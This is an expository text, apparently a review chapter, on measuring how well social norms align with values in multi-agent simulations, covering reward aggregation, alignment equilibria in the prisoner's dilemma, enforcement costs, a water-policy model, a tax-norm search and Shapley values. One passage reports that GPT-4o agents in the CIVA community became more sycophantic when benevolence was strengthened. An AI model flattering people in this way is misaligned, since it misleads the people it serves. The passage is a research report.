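| Safe, Safe, Safe, Unsafe | -0.07 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.1 |
| Safe, Unsafe, Unsafe, Unsafe | -0.07 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Unsafe, Unsafe, Unsafe, Unsafe | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

The drive with the repaired accident ties for first place when drives are ranked by average change or final state, but comes last when they are ranked by average state or worst state. The average state, unlike the worst state, also reflects that one car spent one step in danger and another spent three.

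On a long drive, a single accident barely lowers the average. If a car spends 98 steps in Safe, one in Unsafe and one in Accident, its average is 0.292, compared with 0.3 for a perfect drive. The minimum is -0.3, but it would also be -0.3 after ten accidents. The minimum seems better for a value such as safety, where one disaster can outweigh a lot of uneventful driving, while the average seems better for equality of wealth, where a bad month matters less than a bad decade.

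In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study this choice for agents that learn from rewards. They keep the rewards fixed and change how the agent combines them, for example by taking their sum, mean, minimum or variance. Even in a toy environment with three possible courses of action, different ways of combining the same rewards favour different courses. They mention self-driving as a case for focusing on the worst outcome.

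A designer who uses the worst state has to take the minimum on each path before averaging over the paths. Suppose that half of all drives go Safe, Accident, Safe and the other half go Safe, Safe, Accident. Every drive includes an accident, so the average of the worst scores is -0.3. Averaging over the drives first gives a minimum of 0 instead, because at each step after the starting state half the cars are in Safe and half in Accident. Tang and colleagues report that an early method for seeking the highest reward on a path made this kind of mistake.

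Another option is to weight the steps by time. Sierra and colleagues suggest that the distant future might deserve more weight, but this has a strange effect if the weights apply to changes. With weights w₁ and w₂ on the two steps of a path, the weighted sum is

w₁[u(s₁) - u(s₀)] + w₂[u(s₂) - u(s₁)] = w₂u(s₂) - w₁u(s₀) + (w₁ - w₂)u(s₁)

If the later step has more weight, w₁ - w₂ is negative, so a better state in the middle lowers the score. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, a car that starts in Unsafe scores 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 if it becomes safe at the first step and 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 if it becomes safe only at the second. Applying the same weights to the grades of the two later states gives 0.30 for the early improvement and 0.25 for the late one, which is the sensible order. Someone who wants to favour the future should therefore weight levels rather than changes.

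The designer can also keep the final-state score and put the history into the state. If the model records whether the car has ever had an accident, "Safe after an accident" becomes a separate state, which the designer can grade lower than "Safe". One record like this can double the number of states, and ten can multiply it by 1,024. Tang and colleagues change how rewards combine partly to avoid enlarging the model in this way.

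## Alignment when agents choose how to act

Agents choose among the actions the norms allow, so any score for a norm depends on an assumption about how agents behave. Changing that assumption can change which norm scores highest.

The first proposal, by Sierra and colleagues, gave every transition the same weight. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this amounts to letting both players toss a fair coin in every round. Suppose the designer introduces a fine of 4 for each defection and catches every one. The average gain per player and round is then:

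| Players | No fine | Fine of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Maximise their own gain | 3 | 6 |

Players who toss coins defect half the time regardless of the fine, so it takes an average of 2 from each. Players who maximise their own gain defect if there is no fine and end up with 3 each. With the fine, they cooperate and get 6 each, because cooperating pays better whatever the other player does: 6 instead of 5 if the other cooperates, and 0 instead of -1 if the other defects. So if the value is prosperity, the fine has a negative relative alignment when players toss coins and a positive one when they maximise their own gain. An average with equal weights includes the effect of what a norm forbids or takes away, but misses its deterrent effect.

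### Alignment equilibrium

In *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, Montes and Sierra give each player a strategy, which is a rule for choosing the player's next move based on the history of the game. Strategies belong to the players, while norms come from the designer. They impose no norm on the game, so all the differences between the alignment scores come from the strategies.

They borrow two ideas from game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player can get a higher payoff by changing only his own choice. An alignment equilibrium replaces the choices in a single round with strategies for the whole game, and the payoff with the degree of alignment. The strategies e₁*, e₂*, … form an alignment equilibrium if, for every player i and every other strategy eᵢ that he could adopt,

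Algnᵢ(eᵢ*, the others' strategies) ≥ Algnᵢ(eᵢ, the others' strategies)

Each player's alignment is measured by the value that player cares about, so the two players in a game can pursue different values. If the game lasts one round and the preferences are the payoffs, the definition reduces to the Nash equilibrium.

A set of strategies is a Pareto optimal alignment if no other set raises one player's degree of alignment without lowering another's. An equilibrium is not necessarily Pareto optimal, and one may not exist. A theorem guarantees that ordinary games with finitely many players and actions have a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, but Montes and Sierra leave the corresponding conditions for alignment to future work.

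Their example uses two values. Equality is their Gini-based score, which runs from -1 to 1. Personal gain looks only at what a player receives in the current round, and grades gains of 0, 3, 6 and 9 as -1, -1/3, 1/3 and 1. Suppose the first player cooperates with probability p in every round and the second with probability q. The four possible results of a round have probabilities pq, p(1 - q), (1 - p)q and (1 - p)(1 - q), and weighting the first player's grades by them gives

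Algn(gain) = (4q - 2p - 1)/3

His own cooperation always lowers his score, by up to 2/3, and the other player's cooperation raises it by up to 4/3. The extreme cases are:

| First player | Second player | First player's gain score | Second player's gain score | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always cooperates | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Always cooperates | Always defects | -1 | 1 | -1 |
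| Always defects | Always cooperates | 1 | -1 | -1 |
| Always defects | Always defects | -0.33 | -0.33 | 1 |

If both players care about gain, the only equilibrium is for both to always defect, and each scores -0.33. A player who alone switched to cooperation would drop to -1. The equilibrium is not Pareto optimal, since both would score 0.33 if both cooperated.

Montes and Sierra leave open how norms such as taxes and fines would move the equilibria, but in this case the payoffs are enough to work it out. A player gains exactly 3 by defecting, whatever the other does, so a fine of more than 3 imposed on every defection moves the equilibrium to mutual cooperation and raises both scores from -0.33 to 0.33.

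Montes and Sierra report that if both players care about equality, there are infinitely many equilibria, one for every probability of cooperation that the two players share. This is true when both always cooperate or both always defect, because equality is then perfect, but it fails for the probabilities in between. Suppose the second player cooperates with probability 0.9. If the first does the same, they defect equally often but mostly in different rounds, and the average equality score over ten rounds is about 0.78. If the first player always cooperates, the score is about 0.83, so he has a reason to deviate.

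Even the two safe equilibria make it harder to score a norm. Both give perfect equality, but players earn twice as much in one as in the other. The norm therefore has two possible scores for prosperity, and a designer has to say which equilibrium the players will reach to choose between them.

### When the players hold different values

If the first player cares about gain and the second about equality, the first still does best by defecting in every round. The second can then restore equality only by defecting too, which raises her score from -1 to 1. Both players therefore defect, as two players who care about gain would, although the second has no interest in money. This outcome isn't Pareto optimal either, because mutual cooperation would raise the first player's score from -0.33 to 0.33 and leave the second's at 1.

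The outcome changes if the player who wants equality can react to the other's moves. Montes and Sierra also let the first player choose between three reactive strategies, while the second still cooperates with a fixed probability. The best known of the three, tit-for-tat, chooses its first move by coin toss and then copies the other player's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, a second player who cares about gain scores -0.27 if she never cooperates and 0.27 if she always does, so she cooperates out of self-interest. If the first player cares about gain instead, he defects, and a second player who wants equality defects too. Montes and Sierra conclude that the player with the reactive strategy determines the outcome.

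When the reactive player wants equality and the other wants gain, only tit-for-tat is an equilibrium. The paper also lists a second equilibrium, in which the reactive player follows "mostly cooperate", defecting only after a round in which both defected, and the other player always cooperates. But a reactive player with this strategy never stops cooperating once he has started, so the other player can exploit him. If she cooperates in only 30% of rounds, she earns about 7.1 per round, compared with 5.7 if she always cooperates.

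The same rules, and even the same pair of values, can produce cooperation or defection depending on which player holds which value and who can respond to whom. The example also uses only a few simple strategies. A larger set might contain a better reply to any of them, in which case the equilibrium would disappear.

### Norms that some people break

The fine of 4 works because the designer catches every defection. If the designer caught only half of them, the fine would cost a selfish player an average of 2 per defection, less than the 3 he gains by defecting, so he would keep defecting.

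Some people obey a rule anyway, because they think it right. Suppose one player obeys the ban on defecting and the other breaks it whenever that pays. At a detection rate of one half, the average gains per round are:

| Who obeys | Average gains | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 and 6 | 1 |
| One | 0 and 7 | -1 |
| Neither | 1 and 1 | Equal on average |

Equality is lowest when half the population obeys the ban. A designer who assumes perfect compliance gives the ban a score of 1, but when only one of the two players obeys, the player who ignores it gets everything. The best rule therefore depends on the players. If both are conscientious, the ban is enough and inspections waste money. If one is selfish, the designer needs a higher fine or more inspections, or could improve equality by dropping the ban, provided the conscientious player then defects too.

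Fagundes, Noriega and colleagues (2016), in *Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on normative Markov decision processes*, built both kinds of agent into a model of decision-making under norms. Their norm-compliant agents always obey, while their self-interested agents consider the penalty and the probability that the authority detects a violation. They varied both numbers in a simulation to measure how much an agent gives up by obeying the norms. A designer can use this measure to judge how strong the temptation to break a norm is.

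Enforcement also has a cost for the authority. An earlier experiment, *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement* (Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi, 2014), simulated ten selfish agents who travel along lanes and cannot see one another. Eight norms each prescribe the direction of travel in one lane. The authority turns round and penalises any agent it catches going the wrong way. The agents know the probability of detection, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.13 across simulations of a million steps each. Monitoring becomes rapidly more expensive as detection improves.

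The authority's profit, which is its income from penalties minus the cost of enforcement, was highest at a detection probability of 0.03 and disappeared above about 0.09. Fagundes and colleagues warn that at 0.03 there may be so many violations that the norms no longer coordinate the traffic. They report the profit but not the number of conflicts in the lanes, so the results don't show which detection probability would be best for the travellers. They also give the penalty as 0.1 of a reward unit in one place and 1.0 in another, so the exact location of the peak is unreliable. Still, the experiment shows that revenue is a misleading measure of enforcement, because the authority earns penalties only when somebody breaks the rules.

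If the population changes over time, the right level of enforcement may change with it. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) models an economy of artificial agents that trade with one another, can exclude others from trade, and can act to benefit humans. The population stayed aligned more reliably when agents adjusted both their generosity to humans and their trade exclusions to the current state of the population. Without these adjustments, well-behaved agents may be outcompeted after their release, however carefully each was aligned beforehand.

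A single detection probability also treats all violations alike. Slavkovik and others distinguish direct violations, justified exceptions, civil disobedience and trolling. They propose that the authority waive the sanction for a justified exception, and that it punish civil disobedience but record it as a sign that the norm may need reform. A measure of alignment that counts every violation as a failure would miss this information.

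### Values in a simulated water policy

Real policies affect people who differ in income, habits and values. *The Use of Agent-based Simulation of Public Policy Design* (Noriega and Plaza, 2022) proposes studying such policies with agent-based simulation, which models each person or household separately and derives the overall result from their actions. Its example is household water use in a medium-sized city.

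The agents are households. Each has a social and economic profile, drawn from sources such as the census, and a value profile that sets its priorities. A household takes an action, such as buying a water-saving toilet, only if it has the opportunity, the capability and the motivation. Its values affect the decision through its motivation. The city can change prices, subsidise equipment, set standards for new housing or run information campaigns.

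Noriega and Plaza make a value observable by linking it to a goal with an indicator. For sustainability, the indicator is annual water use per person, and the target might be a 15% cut in domestic use over five years. A satisfaction function then grades how close the city comes to each target, and the designer combines the grades according to how important each value is. In the combination method they illustrate, success on important values can make up for failure on less important ones.

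They propose three assessments of a policy. Effectiveness is how far it achieves the policymakers' agreed goals, adequacy is whether its side effects and costs are reasonable, and acceptance is how well it fits the values of the households and other interested parties. Acceptance has no counterpart in the prisoner's dilemma. Noriega and Plaza point out in *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values* that a household may not care about sustainability, even though the city grades the policy by it. A household's values therefore help determine what it does and also provide a second standard for judging the result.

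The 2022 paper sets out this design but doesn't run the simulation, so it reports no degree of alignment for any water policy. The example draws on a model of Barcelona by Perello-Moragues, Poch and colleagues (2021), which provides the nearest results. *Modelling Domestic Water Use in Metropolitan Areas Using Socio-Cognitive Agents* compares three scenarios with different demographic and cultural trends. In all three, water use per person fell but total use grew. The effects of simple policy measures varied with population growth, cultural change and the influence of households on one another.

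Given these results, whether the policy meets the sustainability target would depend on the indicator. If use per person falls by 15% and the population grows by 20%, total use rises by 2%, since 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. The policy then meets the target when measured by use per person but not by total use. Its effect also depends on cultural trends, so a score from one scenario may not apply to another.

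### Communities of language-model agents

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tests the influence of agents' values more directly. It uses CIVA, a simulated community of language models, and changes the members' values while keeping the environment the same. CIVA does not compare alternative sets of norms or calculate a degree of alignment, but it shows how much a collective outcome can vary when only the agents' values change.

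The main experiments used 25 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Every day, each agent chose one of three factories and shared its output equally with the others working there. Agents could also send messages, give each other resources or attack each other. Each agent had to consume about one unit of resources a day or leave the population. Zhang and colleagues used prompt instructions to strengthen or remove one of Schwartz's ten basic values at a time. Their main measure was the average population over the run divided by the initial population.

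Removing benevolence, the concern for the welfare of people close to oneself, led to a rapid collapse. Strengthening power, the desire for status and control, kept the population low. The effects did not always grow steadily as more agents were affected. The average population changed abruptly when about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence, and when about three quarters had a strong desire for power.

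Zhang and colleagues also estimated the distance between the population's stable level and the threshold below which it tends to collapse. This safety margin was 19.0 agents without any intervention, 5.4 without benevolence and 21.4 without tradition. Removing power reduced the margin to 11.2, even though strengthening power had also harmed the community, so a designer could not assume that reducing a value that seems dangerous always helps.

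One of their measures closely resembles the equality scores used for norms. It is 1 minus the Gini index of the agents' resources, averaged over time, and it rose from 0.5 to 0.7 when Zhang and colleagues strengthened tradition. The rule for sharing factory output stayed the same, so scoring it with this measure would give a different result for each community. Another weakness is that the measure covers only the agents still in the population, so equality can appear to improve when a poor agent starves. Strengthening tradition did slightly reduce population growth.

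The experiments give stronger evidence that agents' values matter than about what any particular value does. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that prompts produce temporary tendencies and may shift several values at once. Scarce resources also make benevolence unusually important for survival. Tests with another model, made by Mistral, showed similar patterns, but the thresholds for collapse differed between models. Some behaviour was unlike what one would expect of people. For example, strengthening benevolence made the agents more sycophantic. A designer who wants to predict how human taxpayers or households will respond to a norm would still need data on those people.

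## Searching for the best norms in a simulated tax society

A method for scoring one normative system can also be used to compare many and choose the best. Sierra and colleagues had framed this as choosing the best subset of a given list of norms. Montes and Sierra (2021) keep the list fixed and use a computer to search for the numbers in it, such as tax rates and fines, that give the highest degree of alignment. The search runs on a simulated society and finishes before the real system starts. *Offline Evolution of Normative Systems* (Hjelmblom, 2015) had already used the same kind of search to design norms, but for efficient problem-solving rather than to promote human values.

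### Rules with blanks to fill in

Their method has four steps:

1. Choose the variables that describe a state of the society.
2. Write the norms, and list the parameters of each norm with the range each parameter may take.
3. Give every value of interest a value semantics, which grades the states.
4. Pick an optimisation algorithm and run one search per value.

The norms in the second step are parametric, which means they have blanks to fill in. For example, a parking rule leaves open the size of the fine, and a rule about television has a yes-or-no parameter for whether the viewer is under age. A norm may also have no parameters. Filling in every blank gives one normative system, and systems that differ only in their parameter settings form a family. The search covers only this family, so it cannot discover a kind of rule that the designer did not think of.

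The designer decides how to divide the rules into norms. Montes and Sierra's only guideline is that parameters that constrain one another should belong to the same norm. For example, if a fund pays fixed shares to several groups, the shares must add up to 100%, so they belong in one norm.

The third step provides the number that the search tries to raise. The degree of alignment of a normative system N with a value v is

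Algn(N, v) = E[fᵥ(out(P))]

Here P is a random path through the normative world, out(P) is its last state, fᵥ is the value semantics, and E is the expected value, the average weighted by probability. If a system leads to a state graded 0.8 three times out of four and to a state graded -0.4 otherwise, its degree of alignment is 0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5. Scoring only the last state is a choice, and it can miss what happens earlier on the path, as the self-driving car example showed.

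The 2021 paper also changes who evaluates the society, which Montes and Sierra consider the more significant departure from Sierra and colleagues. The original proposal starts from each person's preferences and then combines them. In the 2021 paper, a single outside examiner, such as a tax authority, grades the society as a whole. Montes and Sierra justify this for taxes by noting that many tax agencies already monitor everyone's income. Using a single examiner avoids having to combine people's preferences, but only because the examiner alone decides what equality means.

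### A society of 200 taxpayers

The example society has 200 agents, each with a starting wealth drawn at random between 0 and 100. At every step, the program ranks them by wealth and splits them into five groups of 40, from group 1, the poorest, to group 5, the richest. A state consists of every agent's wealth and group. Four norms govern each transition:

| Norm | Parameters | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|
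| Collection | For each group, the fraction of their wealth that members pay into a common fund | 0 to 100% |
| Redistribution | For each group, its share of the fund, which members split equally | 0 to 100%, adding up to 100% |
| Detection | The probability of catching an evader | 0 to 50% |
| Fine | The surcharge for a caught evader | 0 to 100% |

The fund grows by 5% between collection and redistribution. The cap on detection is meant to reflect how hard it is for real authorities to find evaders.

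Ten of the agents are evaders, who try to skip the tax at every transition, and the other 190 always pay. Montes and Sierra describe the norms in the example as regimented, but compliance is fixed only in the sense that no agent ever decides whether to pay, and with ten evaders it is not perfect. Evaders receive their share of the fund like everybody else. When the authority catches an evader, he owes the tax plus the fine, up to all his wealth.

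The papers do not make clear whether the fine is a percentage of the evaded tax or of the evader's wealth. The calculations below use the evaded tax, because the other reading does not fit the published results.

In this economy, nobody earns a wage or buys anything, and the tax falls on wealth, not income. The only source of growth is the 5% return on the fund, so the more the authority collects, the richer the society becomes.

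Each normative system has twelve parameters, eleven of them free because the fifth redistribution share follows from the other four. Trying only ten settings for each free parameter would mean scoring 10¹¹ (a hundred billion) systems.

### Grading equality and fairness

Equality here means economic equality, which the program measures with the Gini index:

Gini = (sum of |xᵢ - xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2 × n² × average wealth)

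The x's are the agents' wealth and n is the number of agents. The index is 0 when all agents have the same wealth and approaches 1 when one agent out of many has everything. The value semantics, 1 - 2 × Gini, converts the index into a grade between 1 and -1.

For example, five people might hold 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, roughly the average holdings of the five groups at the start. The differences between the ten pairs add up to 400. The formula counts each pair twice, which makes 800, and divides by 2 × 25 × 50 = 2,500. The Gini index is therefore 0.32 and the grade for equality is 0.36. In a large population with wealth spread evenly between 0 and 100, the index is 1/3, so the society starts with a grade of about 0.33.

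Fairness means that evaders should be punished for evading. Its value semantics doubles the share of evaders who are in the poorest group, group 1, and subtracts 1. If all ten evaders are in group 1, the grade is 1, and if five are, it is 0. The grade can reach 1 only if group 1 can hold all the evaders, so with more than 40 evaders the designer would have to change the formula.

The zero point of this scale is hard to defend. If evasion had no effect on wealth, one fifth of the evaders would be in the poorest fifth of the population on average, and the grade would be 2 × 0.2 - 1 = -0.6, not the 0 that is supposed to mark a neutral state. The average grade is also -0.6 at the start, before anyone has evaded tax.

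### How the search works

Many optimisation methods follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the score fastest. Computing the gradient normally requires a formula for the score in terms of the parameters. Montes and Sierra have no such formula because they compute the score by running simulations, and they consider deriving one needlessly hard.

The fairness grade shows why the simulated score can't simply replace the formula. A tiny change in a tax rate usually moves no evader from one group to another, so the estimate stays the same, but a slightly larger change moves one evader in one simulated path and the estimate jumps.

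They therefore use a genetic algorithm, which needs to know only which of two candidates scores higher. It keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines the good ones, in a loose imitation of breeding:

1. The program creates 100 normative systems with random parameters.
2. It scores each system by simulating 500 paths of 10 transitions and averaging the grades of the final states.
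3. To choose a parent, it draws two systems at random and takes the better one. A second draw of two gives the other parent.
4. It mixes the parents' parameters to produce two new systems, and adjusts the redistribution shares so that they still add up to 100%.
5. Once there are enough offspring, they replace the old population, except that the 5 best old systems take the places of the 5 worst new ones.
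6. The program returns to the second step unless it has met a stopping rule.

The mixing method, intermediate recombination, has a setting, here 0.25, that controls how far a child's parameters may lie outside the range between its parents'. In the standard version, if one parent has a tax rate of 20% and the other 40%, the child's rate can be anything from 15% to 45%. Because children can go beyond their parents' range, the search keeps exploring without the random mutations that genetic algorithms usually add. Carrying over the 5 best systems ensures that the best score found so far is never lost.

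The search ends when a system scores above 0.9, when 50 rounds pass without a new best system, or after 500 rounds in total.

### The best rules for equality

The two searches produced these collection rates and redistribution shares:

| Search | Rule | Group 1 (poorest) | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 (richest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Collection | 20% | 29% | 26% | 35% | 27% |
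| Equality | Redistribution | 20% | 22% | 19% | 26% | 13% |
| Fairness | Collection | 1% | 30% | 37% | 72% | 66% |
| Fairness | Redistribution | 2% | 23% | 42% | 24% | 9% |

Under the equality norms, evaders are caught 44% of the time and fined 61%. The degree of alignment with equality is 0.95, which corresponds to a Gini index of 0.025. Under the fairness norms, evaders are caught 45% of the time and fined 56%. The degree of alignment with fairness is 0.93, which means that on average 96.5% of the evaders end up in the poorest group.

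One can follow the first transition by hand if one ignores evasion and lets the average member stand for each group:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth at the start | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| After one transition, equality norms | 23 | 38 | 51 | 65 | 76 |
| After one transition, fairness norms | 13 | 54 | 92 | 54 | 44 |

Under the equality norms, the average member of group 5 pays 24.3 and gets back 9.9, while the average member of group 1 pays 2 and gets back 15.2. The gap between them shrinks from 80 to 52 in one transition. The rates hardly need to be progressive to narrow the gap, because a similar percentage takes much more from the rich than from the poor.

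The score of 0.95 is about as expected. With a flat tax of 27%, equal shares and no evaders, each transition would remove 27% of every difference in wealth. After ten transitions, about 4% of each difference would remain, and the grade would be 0.975.

The reason the search did not settle on higher taxes is less clear. Montes and Sierra suggest that taking too much from the rich would make them swap places with the poor, creating new inequality. That can happen when the rates or shares differ between groups, but a flat tax with equal shares never reverses the wealth order of two honest agents.

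The evaders are another reason. Suppose the authority taxed everyone's wealth at 100% and divided the fund equally. Without evaders, all agents would have exactly equal wealth after one transition. But an evader who escapes detection keeps his wealth and also receives a share of the fund. With ten evaders and a detection rate of one half, the grade after ten transitions is about 0.91. A higher tax therefore makes the honest agents equal sooner, but it also increases what evaders can gain.

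### The best rules for fairness

The detection rate and the fine in the fairness norms are close to those in the equality norms, and the fine is slightly lower. Montes and Sierra infer that the fairness norms push evaders into poorer groups mainly by moving money between the groups, rather than by detecting and fining evaders. Undetected evaders tend to rise into the richest groups, so the norms tax these groups heavily and give the money to the middle groups, where most people are honest.

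For example, if the authority catches an evader in group 5, he owes 66% of his wealth in tax plus a fine of 56% of that tax, for a total of 103% of his wealth. He loses everything and then receives his share of the fund, which is about 13 in the first transition. That is usually low enough to put him in group 1. An honest member of group 5 who starts with 90 still has 44 after the transition.

The 40 members of group 1 pay almost no tax, but they share only 2% of the fund, or about 3 each in the first transition. Members of group 2 get 33 each. An evader who has fallen into group 1 therefore has little chance of getting out, whether or not the authority catches him again.

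The same rules have odd effects on honest agents. The average member of the middle group goes from 50 to 92 in one transition, becoming one of the richest agents in the society, and is then taxed at the 66% rate in the next. The middle class that the norms favour is therefore made up of different agents from one step to the next. About 38 of the 40 agents who start in the poorest group are also honest, and they are caught in the same trap as the evaders.

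### High scores for bad outcomes

The 2021 paper describes the two value semantics as proxies, or measurable stand-ins for the values. The search maximises the proxy rather than the value itself, and people who care about that value would strongly object to some of the norms it found.

Under the equality norms, most agents end up with wealth in a very narrow band, but most of the evaders become the richest people in the society. Montes and Sierra admitted in 2021 that this "clearly goes against our sense of what a fair tax code should produce". Their evidence that most evaders become the richest is a plot of one simulated path, and in the 2021 paper they claim only that some evaders are far above the average. The exact number of rich evaders is therefore uncertain.

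The parameters make the tendency easy to explain. With a detection rate of 44% and a fine of 61%, an evader pays on average 0.44 × 1.61 = 0.71 of what an honest agent with the same wealth pays. Evasion saves him 29% of his taxes. (If the fine were a percentage of wealth, an evader in group 5 would pay 0.44 × (27% + 61%), or 39% of his wealth on average, against 27% for an honest agent. The evaders would then tend to end up poor.)

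Ten rich evaders among 200 agents barely raise the Gini index. If all 190 honest agents had 50 and all ten evaders had 75, the index would be 0.023 and the grade for equality 0.95. This society would score about the same as the optimum the search found, even though each evader has 50% more than each honest agent.

The fairness norms put the evaders at the bottom, but they also impoverish many law-abiding agents, most of whom end up in the lower half of the original range of wealth. The grade for fairness does not reflect this because it depends only on the position of the evaders, not on how poor the law-abiding agents are. Group 1, the poorest, always has 40 members, so it includes at least 30 law-abiding agents even when the grade is perfect.

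These are different kinds of failure. The Gini index is a reasonable measure of equality, and a society with a few rich evaders can be very equal. The outcome is unfair, but the search was not set up to consider fairness. The designer's next step is to include both values, as Montes and Sierra go on to do.

The fairness measure, by contrast, does not measure fairness. It is meant to show whether the authority punishes evaders, but it checks only whether they are poor. An evader who was poor from the start and was never caught therefore counts as a success. The measure also ignores honest agents who lose half their wealth because their group contains a few suspected evaders. A closer measure would be the share of evaders who end up with less than they would have had if they had paid their taxes. The program could estimate this by rerunning each path with the evader paying.

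Montes and Sierra advise the designer to inspect the result of a search, revise the norms' parameters or the value semantics if something is unacceptable, and search again until the result is satisfactory. They provide tools for this inspection that measure what each norm contributes and how the result affects other values.

This is sensible advice, but it works only if somebody notices the problem. Here the evaders' wealth was easy to see because the plots marked evaders in a different colour. Harm to a group that nobody thought to mark would be much easier to miss, and a model of a real tax system would have many such groups.

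The designer may have to revise the norms as well as the measure. An evader who owes 100 pays at most 200 when caught, because the fine cannot exceed 100%. Since the authority catches at most half of all attempts, he pays at most 100 on average. Within the ranges that Montes and Sierra allow, evasion therefore never costs more on average than paying the tax in the same transition. Changing the fairness measure cannot lead the search to a norm outside those ranges. Allowing fines of up to 200% would raise the highest possible average payment to 150.

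### How far the results reach

Montes and Sierra present the tax society as a simple illustration and warn that it is not a reliable picture of actual tax policy. Its most important simplification is that agents never change their behaviour. Evaders keep evading however often they are caught, and honest agents keep paying even though they would gain by cheating under the equality norms. If agents reacted to these incentives, the number of evaders would grow, and norms that suit a society with ten evaders might work badly with a hundred. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to depend on how the agents reason and on the proportion of each type. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) extended the tax example to agents that differ from one another and make their own decisions.

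For the same reason, the model makes extreme taxes look harmless. A 100% annual wealth tax would give real people little reason to work or save. The simulation doesn't include work, so the tax can't discourage it, and total wealth increases because more money passes through the growing fund.

The search also does not guarantee that the norms it returns are the best in the family. A genetic algorithm can miss the best solution, and this one stops as soon as a system scores above 0.9. Both published results are above that threshold, so they may be the first systems to pass it rather than the best. The 100% tax scores about 0.91 for equality, which would have been enough to end the search for that value.

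Some odd features of the published rules may have the same cause. The equality norms tax the second-richest group at a higher rate than the richest, and group 2 at a higher rate than group 3, though the goal doesn't seem to require either. Repeating the search with different random starting points would show which features recur, but the papers report only one set of parameters for each value.

Random error in the scores is a smaller problem. With 500 paths, the standard error is at most 0.014 for a score of 0.95 and 0.016 for a score of 0.93. The reported scores are probably slightly too high, because a search that picks the best of many noisy estimates favours systems that scored well by chance. Scoring the selected system again on new paths would remove this bias.

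How much computation a search would take in a larger society is unknown. Even in this one, each round updates an agent's wealth 100 million times (100 systems × 500 paths × 10 transitions × 200 agents), so a search that ran for the full 500 rounds would need 50 billion updates. The 2021 paper warns that even a fairly small number of norms can create a search space too large to explore, and the 2022 paper leaves to future work the question of how the computation grows with the size of the society.

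Changing the rules also takes a lot of computation, because adding a single norm means running the whole search again from scratch. Montes (2023) describes this as a major limitation in her doctoral thesis, *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*. She also came to see lists of parameters as too limited a way to express norms, since real lawmakers add rules to an existing body of law and remove them. The thesis therefore introduces a language in which a designer can write new rules that override older ones. But Montes did not connect this language to an automatic search. She compared the candidate rules by going through all of them, and concluded that the thesis had only partly answered the question of how to automate the design of norms.

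## What each norm contributes and what it costs other values

A search for the best tax rules returns twelve parameters and a score, but it doesn't show which of the four norms produced the score or how the rules affect values left out of the search. Montes and Sierra offer a measure for each of these questions. Sierra's conference keynote slides, *Machines that now what matters* (2025), still list both measures as a step of the method.

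### The society with its norms switched off

Measuring what a norm contributes requires comparing the society with and without it. Montes and Sierra remove a norm by resetting its parameters to those of a baseline normative system. The baseline has the same four norms, but its parameters keep the society in its initial state through any number of transitions. In the tax society, the baseline sets the tax rates, the chance of catching evaders and the fine to zero, and gives each of the five wealth groups 20% of the fund. The fund stays empty, so nobody's wealth changes.

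The baseline's degree of alignment is therefore the average grade of the starting state, which was calculated earlier as about 0.33 for equality and -0.6 for fairness. The paper reports 0.34 and -0.59. With only 200 agents, the expected grade for equality is nearer 0.336, which rounds to 0.34. The difference for fairness is within the random error of 500 simulated paths.

Montes and Sierra found this baseline by intuition and have no general method for finding one. Some models have no baseline because no choice of parameters leaves the society unchanged. For example, if the agents earned wages, their wealth would change under any tax rules.

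### Sharing the credit among norms

The measure of a norm's contribution comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players should divide what they gain by working together. Lloyd Shapley proposed his solution in 1951, and machine learning researchers now use it to estimate how much each input affects a model's prediction. Montes and Sierra treat the norms as the players and the degree of alignment as the gain. The Shapley value of norm i for a value v is

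φᵢ(v) = Σ [|N′|! (|N| - |N′| - 1)! / |N|!] × [Algn(N′ ∪ {i}, v) - Algn(N′, v)]

Here |N| is the number of norms, and the sum runs over every set N′ of norms that leaves out norm i. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders of the norms in which exactly those in N′ come before norm i. The second bracket is the relative alignment, which is how much adding norm i to N′ changes the score. So the Shapley value is the average change in the score from adding norm i, taken over every order in which the norms could be introduced one at a time.

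As an invented example, suppose a town has two norms against littering, one that sends out patrols and one that sets a fine:

| Norms in force | Alignment with cleanliness |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Patrols only | 0.2 |
| Fine only | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.7 |

The patrols add 0.1 to the score if they come first and 0.6 if they come second, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The fine adds nothing if it comes first, because nobody is there to impose it, and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.6, which is the score with both norms minus the score with neither.

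Montes and Sierra prove that the Shapley values of the norms always add up to the alignment of the full system minus that of the baseline, a property called efficiency in game theory. In any given order, the changes lead step by step from the baseline's score to the full system's, so they add up to the difference, and averaging over the orders doesn't alter the total. For the Shapley values to add up to the full system's alignment, the baseline would have to score exactly 0. Montes and Sierra decided against requiring this because such a baseline may not exist and its parameters would be hard to interpret.

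The calculation requires a score for every combination of norms. The tax society has 16 combinations to simulate, but a society with twenty norms would have more than a million.

### Which tax norms matter

The Shapley values below are for three sets of tax rules, each found by a search with a single target. The combined value is one score for both equality and fairness.

| Target of the search | Collection | Redistribution | Detection | Fine | Sum | Alignment minus baseline |
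|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.95 - 0.34 = 0.61 |
| Fairness | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 1.52 | 0.93 + 0.59 = 1.52 |
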